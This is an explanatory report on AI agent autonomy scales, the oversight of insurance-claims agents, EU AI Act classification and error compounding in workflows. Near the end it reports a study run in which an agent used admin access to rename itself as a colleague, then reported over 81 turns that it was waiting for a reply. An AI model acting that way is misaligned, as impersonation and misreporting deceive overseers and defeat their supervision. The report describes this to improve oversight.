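Most levels of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale refer both to the tasks a system can perform and to the oversight it receives. This makes it hard to place an agent that could settle every claim perfectly but must ask permission before each step. Lassiter and Bent classify the scale as one based on capability.

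In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) try to separate the two. They define autonomy only by how far the design excludes the user, and they name each level after the role the user still has.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Controls the agent must have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The agent acts only on request or after approval | Microsoft Copilot |
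| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Either side can hand over control, and both can see progress | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent does most of the work | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | Unblocks the agent and approves consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions that the user can set | Devin |
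| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

To show that the levels don't depend on capability, Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five. At each level the agent has the same model and tools, and the user makes the same request, to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1 the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At L2 the two divide the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work directly or take it over. At L3 the user can pause the agent and ask for changes but can't take over the work.

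L3 and L4 are the hardest levels to tell apart. An L3 agent might ask the user what format the final report should take. An L4 agent might choose the format itself, such as a casual document with bullet points, and ask the user only to confirm it. An L5 agent delivers the finished report without consulting the user.

The insurer could make the same choices. With an L1 agent, the handler works through the claim and asks the agent for help with the invoice. An L3 agent prepares a settlement and asks the handler how much a ten-day delay matters for this customer. An L4 agent asks the handler to approve or reject a settlement of €1,800.

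Feng and colleagues' central claim is that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Their example of a weak agent with high autonomy is a program that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with no one watching. If they are right, a company can't excuse a lack of supervision by pointing out how advanced its model is, because the developers chose not to require supervision.

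This argument is mostly correct, but autonomy and capability aren't completely separate. An L4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. If the user hasn't specified the conditions in advance, recognising them depends on the agent's capability. An agent that fails to recognise that closing a claim also cancels the driver's right to a hire car will close it without asking. For that action, it has behaved like an L5 agent, whatever its designers intended. A limit in ordinary code, such as a block on every payment above €2,000, doesn't have this weakness, but it covers only the cases that somebody thought of.

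Another difficulty is that Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be a person or another AI agent. When the workflow agent calls the invoice checker, the workflow agent is the user. The checker could then consult its user at every step, and so have low autonomy, without involving a human. If the driver starts the process by uploading her claim, she may well be the user of the insurer's agent, although its principal is the insurer. An agent that asks her for more photographs every day involves its user a great deal but gives the insurer's staff no control over the payment. A rule based on these levels would need to specify which person must be involved.

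### Testing for the level

Developers might understate an agent's level of autonomy, so Feng and colleagues propose a test called the *assisted evaluation*. It finds the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a set success rate, *T*, whereas ordinary benchmarks measure how often an agent succeeds alone. They want the test partly as a basis for certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy.

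1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches *T*, it is an L5 agent.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, as at L4.
3. If it still falls short, the user gives advice as at L3, and so on down the levels.
4. The user keeps a record of every kind of help given, and the evaluator assigns the level from that record once the agent reaches *T*.

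The user can be a person or another AI system. Reaching L1 takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects for the agent, then moving up or down.

Suppose the insurer tests its agent on old claims with known correct outcomes. The agent settles 88% correctly alone, 93% when a handler can approve or reject its choices, and 97% when the handler also gives advice. (The figures are invented.) The level then depends on *T*:

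| Required success rate | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% | L5 |
| 90% | L4 |
| 95% | L3 |

Raising the standard lowers the agent's measured autonomy, even though the agent is the same in every row. A better model would raise the measured autonomy again without any change in the design, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. The test does detect some design choices. For example, an agent built to stop and wait for approval will fail the first round however good it is, because nobody answers. But the test mostly ranks agents without such stops by how well they work alone.

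This result is still useful to an insurer deciding how much help to give its agent, because it shows how much the agent needs. The definition, however, concerns how much involvement the agent actually gets, and a regulator would want to know both. An agent that runs at L5 but needs L3 supervision is a much better target for inspection than one that can manage at L5. A success rate also doesn't show how serious the failures are. The 3% of claims that the agent gets wrong even with advice might be small overpayments or refusals of people who have lost their only car.

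Lassiter and Bent list a simpler measure for agents already in use, the *human intervention rate*, which is the share of tasks in which a supervisor had to approve, reverse or correct something. If a claims handler steps in on 40 of 1,000 claims, the rate is 4%. Counting interventions per step can also help in comparing long processes with short ones. The measure's weakness is that the rate can fall either because the agent is making fewer mistakes or because the handler, tired of approving things, has stopped checking.

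### What products on the market do

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) is the broadest attempt to apply these levels to real products. It documented 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025.

The index started with 95 candidates, which came from research queries run on language models and were checked against existing lists and with two experts on Chinese products. To be included, a product had to pass three sets of criteria. First, it had to meet a fairly demanding definition of an agent, which required it to be able to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer, and handle new tasks. Second, it had to matter, for instance because many people searched for it or because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. Third, it had to be a general-purpose product that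 the public could use without programming.

Seven researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, covering topics such as the developer, tools, controls and safety testing. The same researcher handled a given field for every product, so one person judged all the autonomy levels, for example. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry, and the team resolved disagreements over 37 fields by discussion. The team also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

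The autonomy levels, on Feng and colleagues' scale, differed by kind of product:

| Kind of product | Number | Typical levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents, which operate websites | 5 | L4 to L5 |
| Business platforms for building agents | 13 | L1 to L2 while the customer designs the agent, L3 to L5 once it runs |

Business platforms have two autonomy figures, one for design and one for operation, and the difference matters because an insurer might well build its claims agent on such a platform. Employees are firmly in charge while they set up the process by dragging boxes around a screen. Once the agent is running, an incoming email can trigger it with no person involved. If an insurer described only its oversight of the design phase, the description would be accurate but would omit how the agent is overseen while it handles claims.

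Single products also covered several levels. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, ranged from L1 to L4, depending on whether the user had asked it only to make plans or had switched on automatic approval. A rule that assigned each product one level would therefore often be wrong about how a given customer was using it. The scales also line up poorly with each other. Staufer and colleagues treated A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as equivalent to L2 on Feng's. Lassiter and Bent repeat a 2025 finding that no fully autonomous agents are in operation, while the index puts several products at L5. Presumably "fully autonomous" in that finding means more than a browser agent that can't be interrupted.

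Approval requirements mostly depended on how risky an action was. Some programming agents asked before editing files or running commands, and four browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, generally went ahead without asking once the user had started it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. They found none for four products that could act on their own (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n). On some business platforms, the customer could only stop every agent at once. An insurer with thousands of open claims would be reluctant to do that over one unusual payment.

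Information about safety was scarcer. The index has eight safety fields for each product, covering matters such as protective measures, test results and known incidents, and 135 of the 240 fields were empty. The share of empty fields was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants, so the products with the highest autonomy tended to have the least published about their safety. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 products. Only four products had a published safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. A report on the model alone leaves out the agent's tools, which create much of the risk.

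Staufer and colleagues used only public material, such as documentation, websites and demonstrations, plus what companies told them. They sometimes tried out an interface, but they didn't test how the agents behaved. An empty field means that they found no public information, and the company may have tested the agent thoroughly and kept the results private. A documented stop button, on the other hand, may not work well. An assisted evaluation of the same 30 products might produce quite different autonomy levels.

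The index also leaves out agents built for one field and agents that companies use only internally, so a specialised claims agent like the one in the example would not appear in it. It is nearly a year old, and the market changes every few weeks. It is still good evidence of what the makers of prominent agents chose to tell the public, but a buyer who wants to know how an agent behaves would usually have to find out independently.

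### What a single number leaves out

Many people who work with these scales think that a single scale leaves out too much. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special issue of an engineering journal on the subject, which opens with a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University on the assumptions behind such frameworks. The strongest objections are that these scales don't record whether anyone can undo an action, how many actions the agent takes, or how many agents are running.

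A simple sum shows how much these can matter. Suppose an insurer runs *n* copies of a payment agent. Each makes *a* payments a day, a share *e* of them wrong, with an average loss of *c*, and the insurer later recovers a share *r* of the money. The expected loss per day is:

*n* × *a* × *e* × *c* × (1 − *r*)

An agent makes 40 payments a day and gets 1% of them wrong, at €1,800 each. If three quarters of the money can be recovered, the errors cost the insurer an average of €180 a day for one agent and €9,000 for fifty copies. If none can be recovered, fifty copies cost €36,000 a day. The agents' autonomy is the same in each case, because each agent involves its user to the same degree. These averages also understate the risk of running many copies, which share the same flaws. A new style of invoice that confuses one agent may confuse all fifty on the same morning.

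Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept part of this objection. They suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added to the efficacy matrix, and note that putting an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users sharply raises its efficacy. The matrix can record such an increase only if someone judges that a "minor" impact has become an "intermediate" one.

Some programmers now run hundreds of agents at once, and the number has become a practical problem. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, argues that the usual scale of autonomy confuses how much a person lets a single agent do on its own with how well that person can coordinate many agents. Osmani proposes measuring these separately, as *agency* and *orchestration*. Agency runs from suggesting an action and waiting to pursuing a goal and returning with evidence. Orchestration runs from one agent on one task to a system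 that takes jobs from a queue, assigns them to many agents, and calls on a person only when something fails.

Separating the two makes it easier to see where supervision weakens. A handler with one L4 agent might receive ten approval requests a day and read them all, but with fifty such agents the handler would receive five hundred. Osmani mentions that programmers already have a separate reviewer agent give some of the approvals. This needn't change the level on Feng and colleagues' scale, since the approver can be an AI system, but it may mean that no person looks at a driver's claim.

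A ladder is easier to use than a set of separate scales. A claims manager can remember five user roles and explain them to a new employee. Four dimensions, or seven with speed, scale and reversibility added, describe an agent more fully but don't produce a ranking, so somebody still has to decide whether an agent at A.3 and E.4 needs more supervision than one at A.4 and E.3. Using a ladder also requires a company to state what its staff are supposed to do while the agent runs.

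Problems arise when an autonomy level is used to measure risk. It is probably better to assign the level to a particular action instead of the whole product, and to record the other facts next to it in ordinary units. For the insurer's agent, the entry might read: pays repair invoices at L5 up to €2,000 each, at most 40 a day per copy; fifty copies; the bank can recall a payment within a day; a named manager can stop one copy without stopping the rest. An inspector could check every item in that entry, unlike a bare "level 4".

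## How much supervision does a task-specific agent need?

The invoice checker is the easiest of the insurer's agents to supervise. It does one job, and every run ends in a note that a claims handler can compare with the invoice and the photographs. The insurer can find out how often the notes are wrong without understanding the language model.

### Checking the output

The insurer first has to define a correct note. Part of this is simple, since the total in the note should equal the total on the invoice. Judging whether the bill matches the damage is harder, because two experienced handlers may disagree about whether a bumper needed replacing or just repainting. If handlers disagree on 4% of claims, an error rate of 2% for the checker means very little. The insurer would do better to write a rule for the claims handlers disagree on, or send them to a person.

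The next step is a test set of old claims with answers the handlers have agreed on. The insurer can fill it with known difficulties, such as handwritten bills, duplicates and photographs of the wrong car, and run the checker on it before any real claim depends on the result. But such a test set has a higher share of hard cases than ordinary work, so the score isn't the error rate in use. To estimate that rate, the insurer has to have someone recheck a random sample of live notes.

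Suppose a handler rechecks 300 random notes and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that all 300 notes are correct is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the checker gets no more than about 1% of notes wrong. For samples above about 30, dividing 3 by the number of clean outputs gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

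| Random notes, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Handler's time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 250 hours |

A single mistake among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. The total number of invoices hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. An insurer with 20,000 invoices a year and one with two million both need 300 notes without a mistake to get the bound down to 1%, though for the second insurer 1% would be 20,000 wrong notes a year.

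The calculation works only if the sample is random. An insurer that rechecks only the claims customers complain about will miss most overpayments, because few people complain about receiving too much money. The handler should also work from the documents before reading the checker's note, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen.

### When a clean sample misleads

A sample can stop being representative when invoices change. Suppose the handler checks a sample in March and finds no errors, but in April a large chain of garages adopts a new layout that prints the price before tax where the total used to be. If the new layout makes up 5% of invoices and the checker misreads one in five of them, the error rate rises by one percentage point, which the March sample could not have revealed.

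Continuous sampling would catch the problem slowly. If the handler rechecks ten notes a day, they will find the first of these errors after about ten days on average. At 500 invoices a day, the checker will have misread about 50 by then. The insurer can react faster if it also monitors what goes into the checker, for example by sending any unfamiliar layout to a person until someone has tested the checker on it. A new version of the language model can cause the same problem even if the invoices don't change, so the insurer should rerun the test set after every update.

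Sampling also takes no account of how much an error costs. Suppose one note in 100 gets a minor item wrong, which costs €20, and one in 1,000 misplaces a decimal point, turning €1,800 into €18,000. If nobody notices these mistakes before payment, the minor ones cost an average of €0.20 per invoice and the misplaced decimals cost €16.20. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one minor mistake, but only a 26% chance of including a misplaced decimal.

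So the insurer should check some invoices more closely than others. A person could review every invoice above €10,000, of which there are few, and a sample of the rest. This would catch the €18,000 headlamp but not the opposite error, where an €18,000 repair becomes €1,800 and the garage is underpaid. Ordinary code could add up the items on every invoice and compare the sum with the total, which would catch many errors of both kinds.

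### A chatbot's wrong answer

A wrong note stays inside the insurer's office until a handler acts on it. Some narrow systems send their output directly to customers, and the best-known legal case about such a system involves an airline.

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt took the trip and applied within the 90 days. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

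Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. Rivers also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

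The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation and did not enforce the chatbot's statement as a contract, but in practice Moffatt got the discount the chatbot had described.

The ruling's legal weight is limited. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* says the rules on AI and corporate liability "probably won't be written in small claims court". Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development, because earlier law already dealt with people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance. Still, it would be surprising if a higher court let a company deny responsibility for its own website.

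The decision doesn't explain what reasonable care would have involved. Random sampling might well have missed the mistake. If one conversation in 500 was about bereavement fares, a sample of 300 would have had about a 55% chance of including none. A test set with a few questions on each airline policy would probably have exposed the mistake in an afternoon, because the correct answer was already on the website.

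Most definitions of an agent would exclude this chatbot, which apparently only answered questions. It had no payment tool and couldn't issue a ticket. It still cost its owner money because a customer reasonably relied on its answers.

### The high-risk category in EU law

Moffatt could only get money back after losing it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on companies before anything goes wrong. Among the AI systems the Act allows, those in its high-risk category carry the heaviest duties, including requirements for accuracy and human oversight.

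An AI system can fall into the category in two ways. The first is by being a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. The second is by having a use listed in an annex to the Act, which groups uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list covers software that scores people's creditworthiness for a mortgage.

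None of these duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's July 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published.

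The amendment also keeps an exception for older systems. If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A tool launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from these duties for years, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### The exemption for narrow tasks

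Article 6(3) of the Act takes some systems with a listed use back out of the category. The amendment left it unchanged. A system qualifies if its developer intends it to do any one of these:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
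- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. The draft dates from 19 May and isn't binding. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

Under the draft, software that turns scanned visa documents into text, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates is doing a narrow procedural task. If it also scores the documents or labels them as more or less useful, it is judging them and no longer qualifies. A system doing preparatory work may give an official the relevant legal provisions, but one that makes a specific recommendation on the case plays too large a part in the decision. Requiring a person to be involved does not by itself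 exempt a system.

The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so a system with a listed use always counts as high-risk if it does this. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Customs software that rates the risk of a consignment from its route and container number isn't profiling, according to the European Commission, because it evaluates goods rather than people.

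Neither the invoice checker nor a version that also scores drivers for fraud has a use on the high-risk list. The only insurance use listed is assessing risk and setting prices for life and health cover. The European Commission states that car insurance is not covered, that claims management is excluded even in health insurance, and that fraud detection should not generally count as high-risk. The invoice checker therefore doesn't need the Article 6(3) exemption. Profiling drivers doesn't make the fraud scorer high-risk either, because the profiling exception applies only to systems that already have a listed use.

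The exemption would matter if the insurer used similar software on applications for health insurance:

| What the agent does | Car insurance claims | Applications for health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Copies figures from documents into a form | Not high-risk | Can be exempt, if it is separate from the system that assesses the applicant |
| Recommends accepting or refusing | Not high-risk | High-risk |
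| Scores people for likely fraud | Not high-risk | High-risk as a feature of the system that assesses the applicant, but not as a genuinely distinct system |

The last cell seems to give companies a reason to sell the fraud score as a separate product. To prevent this, the draft guidelines treat several components as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, and they specifically mention agentic systems. A copying tool that would be exempt on its own can therefore lose its exemption as part of such a system. People will probably continue to disagree about how separate the components must be to count as different systems.

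The developer decides whether its system is exempt, but it must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can request the assessment and overrule it, and they can fine a developer that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The amendment kept the registration requirement but shortened the form.

The high-risk list can reasonably leave out car insurance claims. It is meant to be short, a claim for a bumper matters less than access to health insurance, and data protection law still applies to the fraud score. But a driver who needs her car for work could lose more from a wrong fraud score than from a slightly higher health premium, so the insurer shouldn't use "not high-risk" to decide how much checking the score needs.

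### Does narrow mean low risk?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents that only follow predefined workflows may need minimal oversight, while those that act independently may need more rigorous safety checks and monitoring. This is about right for the basic invoice checker, because its mistakes are easy to recognise, a handler can correct them before payment, and it has no tools for any other task.

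The fraud scorer is just as narrow, since it only adds a number to the file. But if it gives a driver a score of 0.7, nobody can check that score against the documents the way they can check an invoice total. The insurer can only compare the scores of many drivers with what later turned out to be true, and it mostly learns the truth about the claims it investigates, which are the ones with high scores. Fraud with a low score therefore usually goes unrecorded. To find it, the insurer would have to investigate some low-scoring claims at random, which would be expensive.

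The fraud score can also decide the claim. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the scorer flags 80 of those along with 5% of the honest ones. That is 575 flagged claims, of which 495, or 86%, are honest. If the handlers investigate each flagged claim quickly and fairly, most of the honest drivers face only a short delay. If the fraud team has a two-month backlog, or a busy handler refuses flagged claims whenever a document is missing, the flag has more or less decided the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning about credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

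An insurer can measure how much the score influences its handlers by hiding it from them for a random set of flagged claims and comparing the results with those of other flagged claims. If, hypothetically, handlers refused 4% of claims when they couldn't see the score and 30% when they could, the score would be more than preparatory. A developer can't run this test before selling the software, because the result depends on the buyer's staff and workload. This is a weakness of Article 6(3), which relies on what the developer intends the system to do. The buyer may treat a score as a decision even if the developer honestly described it as background information.

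The other problem is that narrow agents tend not to stay narrow. The invoice checker might change like this over a year:

1. In January it reads invoices and leaves notes.
2. In March a programmer gives it an email tool, so that it can ask garages for missing pages.
3. In June the handlers ask it to add a recommended payment to each note, which saves them some typing.
4. In September the payment software starts to accept recommendations below €200 without a handler.

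The insurer has had a decision-execution agent since September, though each step towards it was sensible and none looked like a decision to let an AI agent pay claims. The insurer's evidence that the agent is safe is still a sample of 300 notes from January. That sample measured how well the checker read invoices, and it included no emails to garages or recommended payments.

The job can also grow without any new tool. If the fraud team starts using the notes to tally each driver's mismatches, the checker's reading errors will count against drivers even though its software hasn't changed. A driver whose garage uses a confusing layout will then look dishonest.

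European law addresses part of this. As the European Commission explains, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. The insurer would probably take on those duties if it adapted the checker to help price life insurance. But the change in September, which lets the agent pay people without anyone's approval, would not make it high-risk, because paying car insurance claims isn't a listed use. Even for a listed use, a company with an older system could make a series of small changes and argue that none was significant.

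The insurer will mostly have to watch for this itself. It can keep a list of the checker's tools and of everyone who uses its notes, and require a named manager to approve any addition. The harness should block any tool that isn't on the list, so that a programmer in a hurry can't skip the approval. Each addition should also get its own test set and random sample. For the September change, a handler rechecks a random sample of 300 recommended payments below €200 before the payment software accepts any of them.

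## What new problems come with agents that run whole workflows?

A workflow agent takes a claim from the driver's first email to a file that is ready for a decision. The bumper and headlamp claim might take twenty steps across the insurer's email, policy database and claim files, and the invoice checker would do only one of them. Most of the steps are easy, but later steps build on earlier ones, and a single piece of software needs access to all of these systems.

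### Fixed steps and chosen steps

The insurer can build such a system as a sequence fixed in code, with models doing the work within each step, or it can let a model choose the steps. When Anthropic drew this line between "workflows" and "agents" in December 2024, it also described five common patterns for workflows:

| Pattern | How it works | In the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining | Each model call works on the output of the previous one, and ordinary code can check the result in between | Read the invoice, compare it with the photographs, draft a note |
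| Routing | A classifier sorts the case and sends it to a specialised process | Send injuries to a person and headlamps to the queue for simple cases |
| Parallel work | Several calls run at once, and code combines their results | Check the policy and the photographs together, or have three calls vote on one photograph |
| Orchestrator with workers | One model splits up the task and hands the pieces to others | Decide that this claim needs a translation and a weather report |
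| Evaluator loop | One model writes a draft, another criticises it, and they repeat | Redraft the letter to the driver until it answers her questions |

Anthropic lists the orchestrator as a workflow, although it fits that category awkwardly because a model decides the subtasks during the run.

Anthropic advised starting with the simplest design that works and using self-directing agents only where nobody can predict the steps. A fixed sequence suits an ordinary insurance claim for a damaged bumper. But if the driver had lent the car to a neighbour and the garage has since gone out of business, a sequence written in advance probably won't be able to handle the claim.

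Companies seem to have followed this advice, at least at first. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows, and 68% of the surveyed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. One team's agent, which helps doctors get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up coverage, reviews medical need and identifies risks in that order, but works freely within each step. The sample overrepresents the researchers' own contacts and is a year old, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

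Since then, models have started to write the sequence themselves. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a feature of Claude Code in which the model writes a short program to start and coordinate other agents for the task at hand. Anthropic gives three reasons for not leaving a long task to a single run. The model may stop early, for example after 35 of 50 items. It tends to favour its own results when checking them. It can also lose track of the original goal as the software summarises earlier steps to save space, so an instruction such as "don't call the driver at work" may disappear from the summary.

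These programs blur the 2024 distinction because their steps are fixed in code that no person wrote. They help a supervisor, who can read the program before it runs. But an insurer with 500 claims a day won't read 500 programs. It would do better to approve one and reuse it, which would make it an ordinary fixed workflow.

### How errors add up

Suppose each step of a workflow succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps, and nobody corrects mistakes. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is then *p*ⁿ. If each step is 99% reliable, about 82% of twenty-step workflows are free of errors (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 95% per step, only about 36% are.

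*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to work out how long a task can be if a share *s* of runs has to succeed:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

When each step is 99% reliable, 80% of runs are still clean after 22 steps, and half are after 69. If the insurer wants 99% of claims to be clean, the workflow can have only one step. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% allows about ten times as many steps for each of these targets, so a gain that looks trivial in a test of single steps can matter a great deal for a workflow agent.

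Checks help for the same reason. Suppose a check finds and fixes 80% of the errors made before it:

| Reliability of each step | No check | One check, after step 10 | A check after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 89% | 96% |
| 95% | 36% | 54% | 82% |

With a check after every step, a workflow whose steps are 95% reliable does as well as an unchecked workflow whose steps are 99% reliable. But if each check also raises a false alarm on 5% of correct steps, a twenty-step claim will produce about one false alarm on average.

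*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this approach to its limit by splitting a task into the smallest possible pieces and correcting errors at each one. The result shows that long tasks don't have to fail, but the method depends on a task that splits neatly, unlike judging whether the driver's story fits the photographs.

Compounding errors may explain why self-directing agents sometimes do worse than simpler designs. In *Less Is More* (2026), an agent running on an open model got 25.0% of its code-analysis tasks right, while a more structured approach with the same model got 58.3%. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and even if each step had a 90% chance of being right, only about 60% of such runs would be free of errors. But the experiment didn't separate compounding from other causes. The agent also got stuck gathering background information and misread correct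 results, which newer models would presumably do less often.

### Why real runs don't follow the formula

The formula assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on agents that wrote software and operated computers, as part of a study of 2,518 runs. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software work and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%.

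In step 3 of a claim, for example, the agent might open the policy of another driver with the same surname. It would then read that policy's excess (the part of the bill that the driver pays herself), subtract it from the €1,800 and draft a letter with the result. Even if it did each of these later tasks competently, the results would be wrong for the driver in this claim.

When an agent's errors cluster, more runs finish without any, but the remaining runs contain more errors each. At the rates for software work, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, about 37% of twenty-step runs would be error-free, compared with about 54% when they cluster. An insurer should therefore expect many error-free files and some very bad ones, which an average error rate per step won't show.

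*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to correlated errors. But clustering alone would tend to make success fall more slowly, so a likelier explanation is that steps become less reliable as a run goes on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that step accuracy isn't constant. The evidence is mixed, since *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites a preprint in which success declined with the number of steps much as independent errors would predict.

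Agents can also correct their own mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, agents still solved the task 30.5% of the time after a first mistake. In 38.5% of cases they never noticed the mistake, and when there was no visible error they caught it in only about one run in seven.

Feedback from the environment mattered more than the agent's ability to reflect. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because tests exposed the errors and confirmed the fixes. Agents operating a computer usually noticed that something was wrong, but solved the task only 19% of the time because they got much less feedback on whether a fix had worked.

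If *r* is the chance of recovering after a mistake, the share of runs that end well is:

*p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*ⁿ) × *r*

With twenty steps at 95%, this gives 82% if the recovery rate *r* is 72%, and 48% if *r* is 19%. These results are only illustrative because the two recovery rates come from quite different work. They do show that good feedback can help as much as a check after every step.

Newer models haven't removed the problem. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game, found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors. They were worse at preparing for later stages and at remembering small final steps when no error message prompted them. A workflow agent with this weakness might settle everything with the garage and then forget to tell the driver that her car is ready.

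Handling claims looks more like operating a computer than writing software, because no test fails when a claim goes to the wrong team. The insurance-approval team that Pan and colleagues describe learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. An insurer can create some feedback by using ordinary code to return an error if the registration number on the invoice doesn't match the one on the policy, which the agent can then react to. In the example of the two drivers with the same surname, this would stop the mistake as soon as the agent compared the two documents.

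### When every step looks right

In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step looked correct on its own. A supervisor who checks only the last step will therefore miss most failures.

Checking random steps doesn't solve this either. Suppose a handler examines 300 random steps and finds no mistakes. As with the invoice notes, this puts the error rate below about 1%, but here that is the rate per step. If errors are independent, up to 18% of twenty-step claims could still contain a mistake. To bring the bound for whole claims down to 1%, the handler has to read 300 complete claims, or 6,000 steps. A handler who sees each step in isolation could also approve every step that followed the mix-up between the two drivers, because each was correct for the policy the agent had opened.

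The record of a run often contains evidence of a mistake before the run fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The original fault typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs and no human checked its accuracy, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

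Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, which sounded reasonable each time.

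Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have fixed only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. A supervisor who restarts a stuck claim also needs to correct the instructions.

Step-by-step checks also miss cases where an agent does the right things in the wrong order. *AgentOrch* (2026) scores automated business processes on the order of their steps as well as their content, because company procedures specify how staff do a job, not just the result. If the insurer's agent tells the garage to start work before checking whether the policy was valid, the finished file may contain every required document, but the insurer may owe the garage for a repair it doesn't cover.

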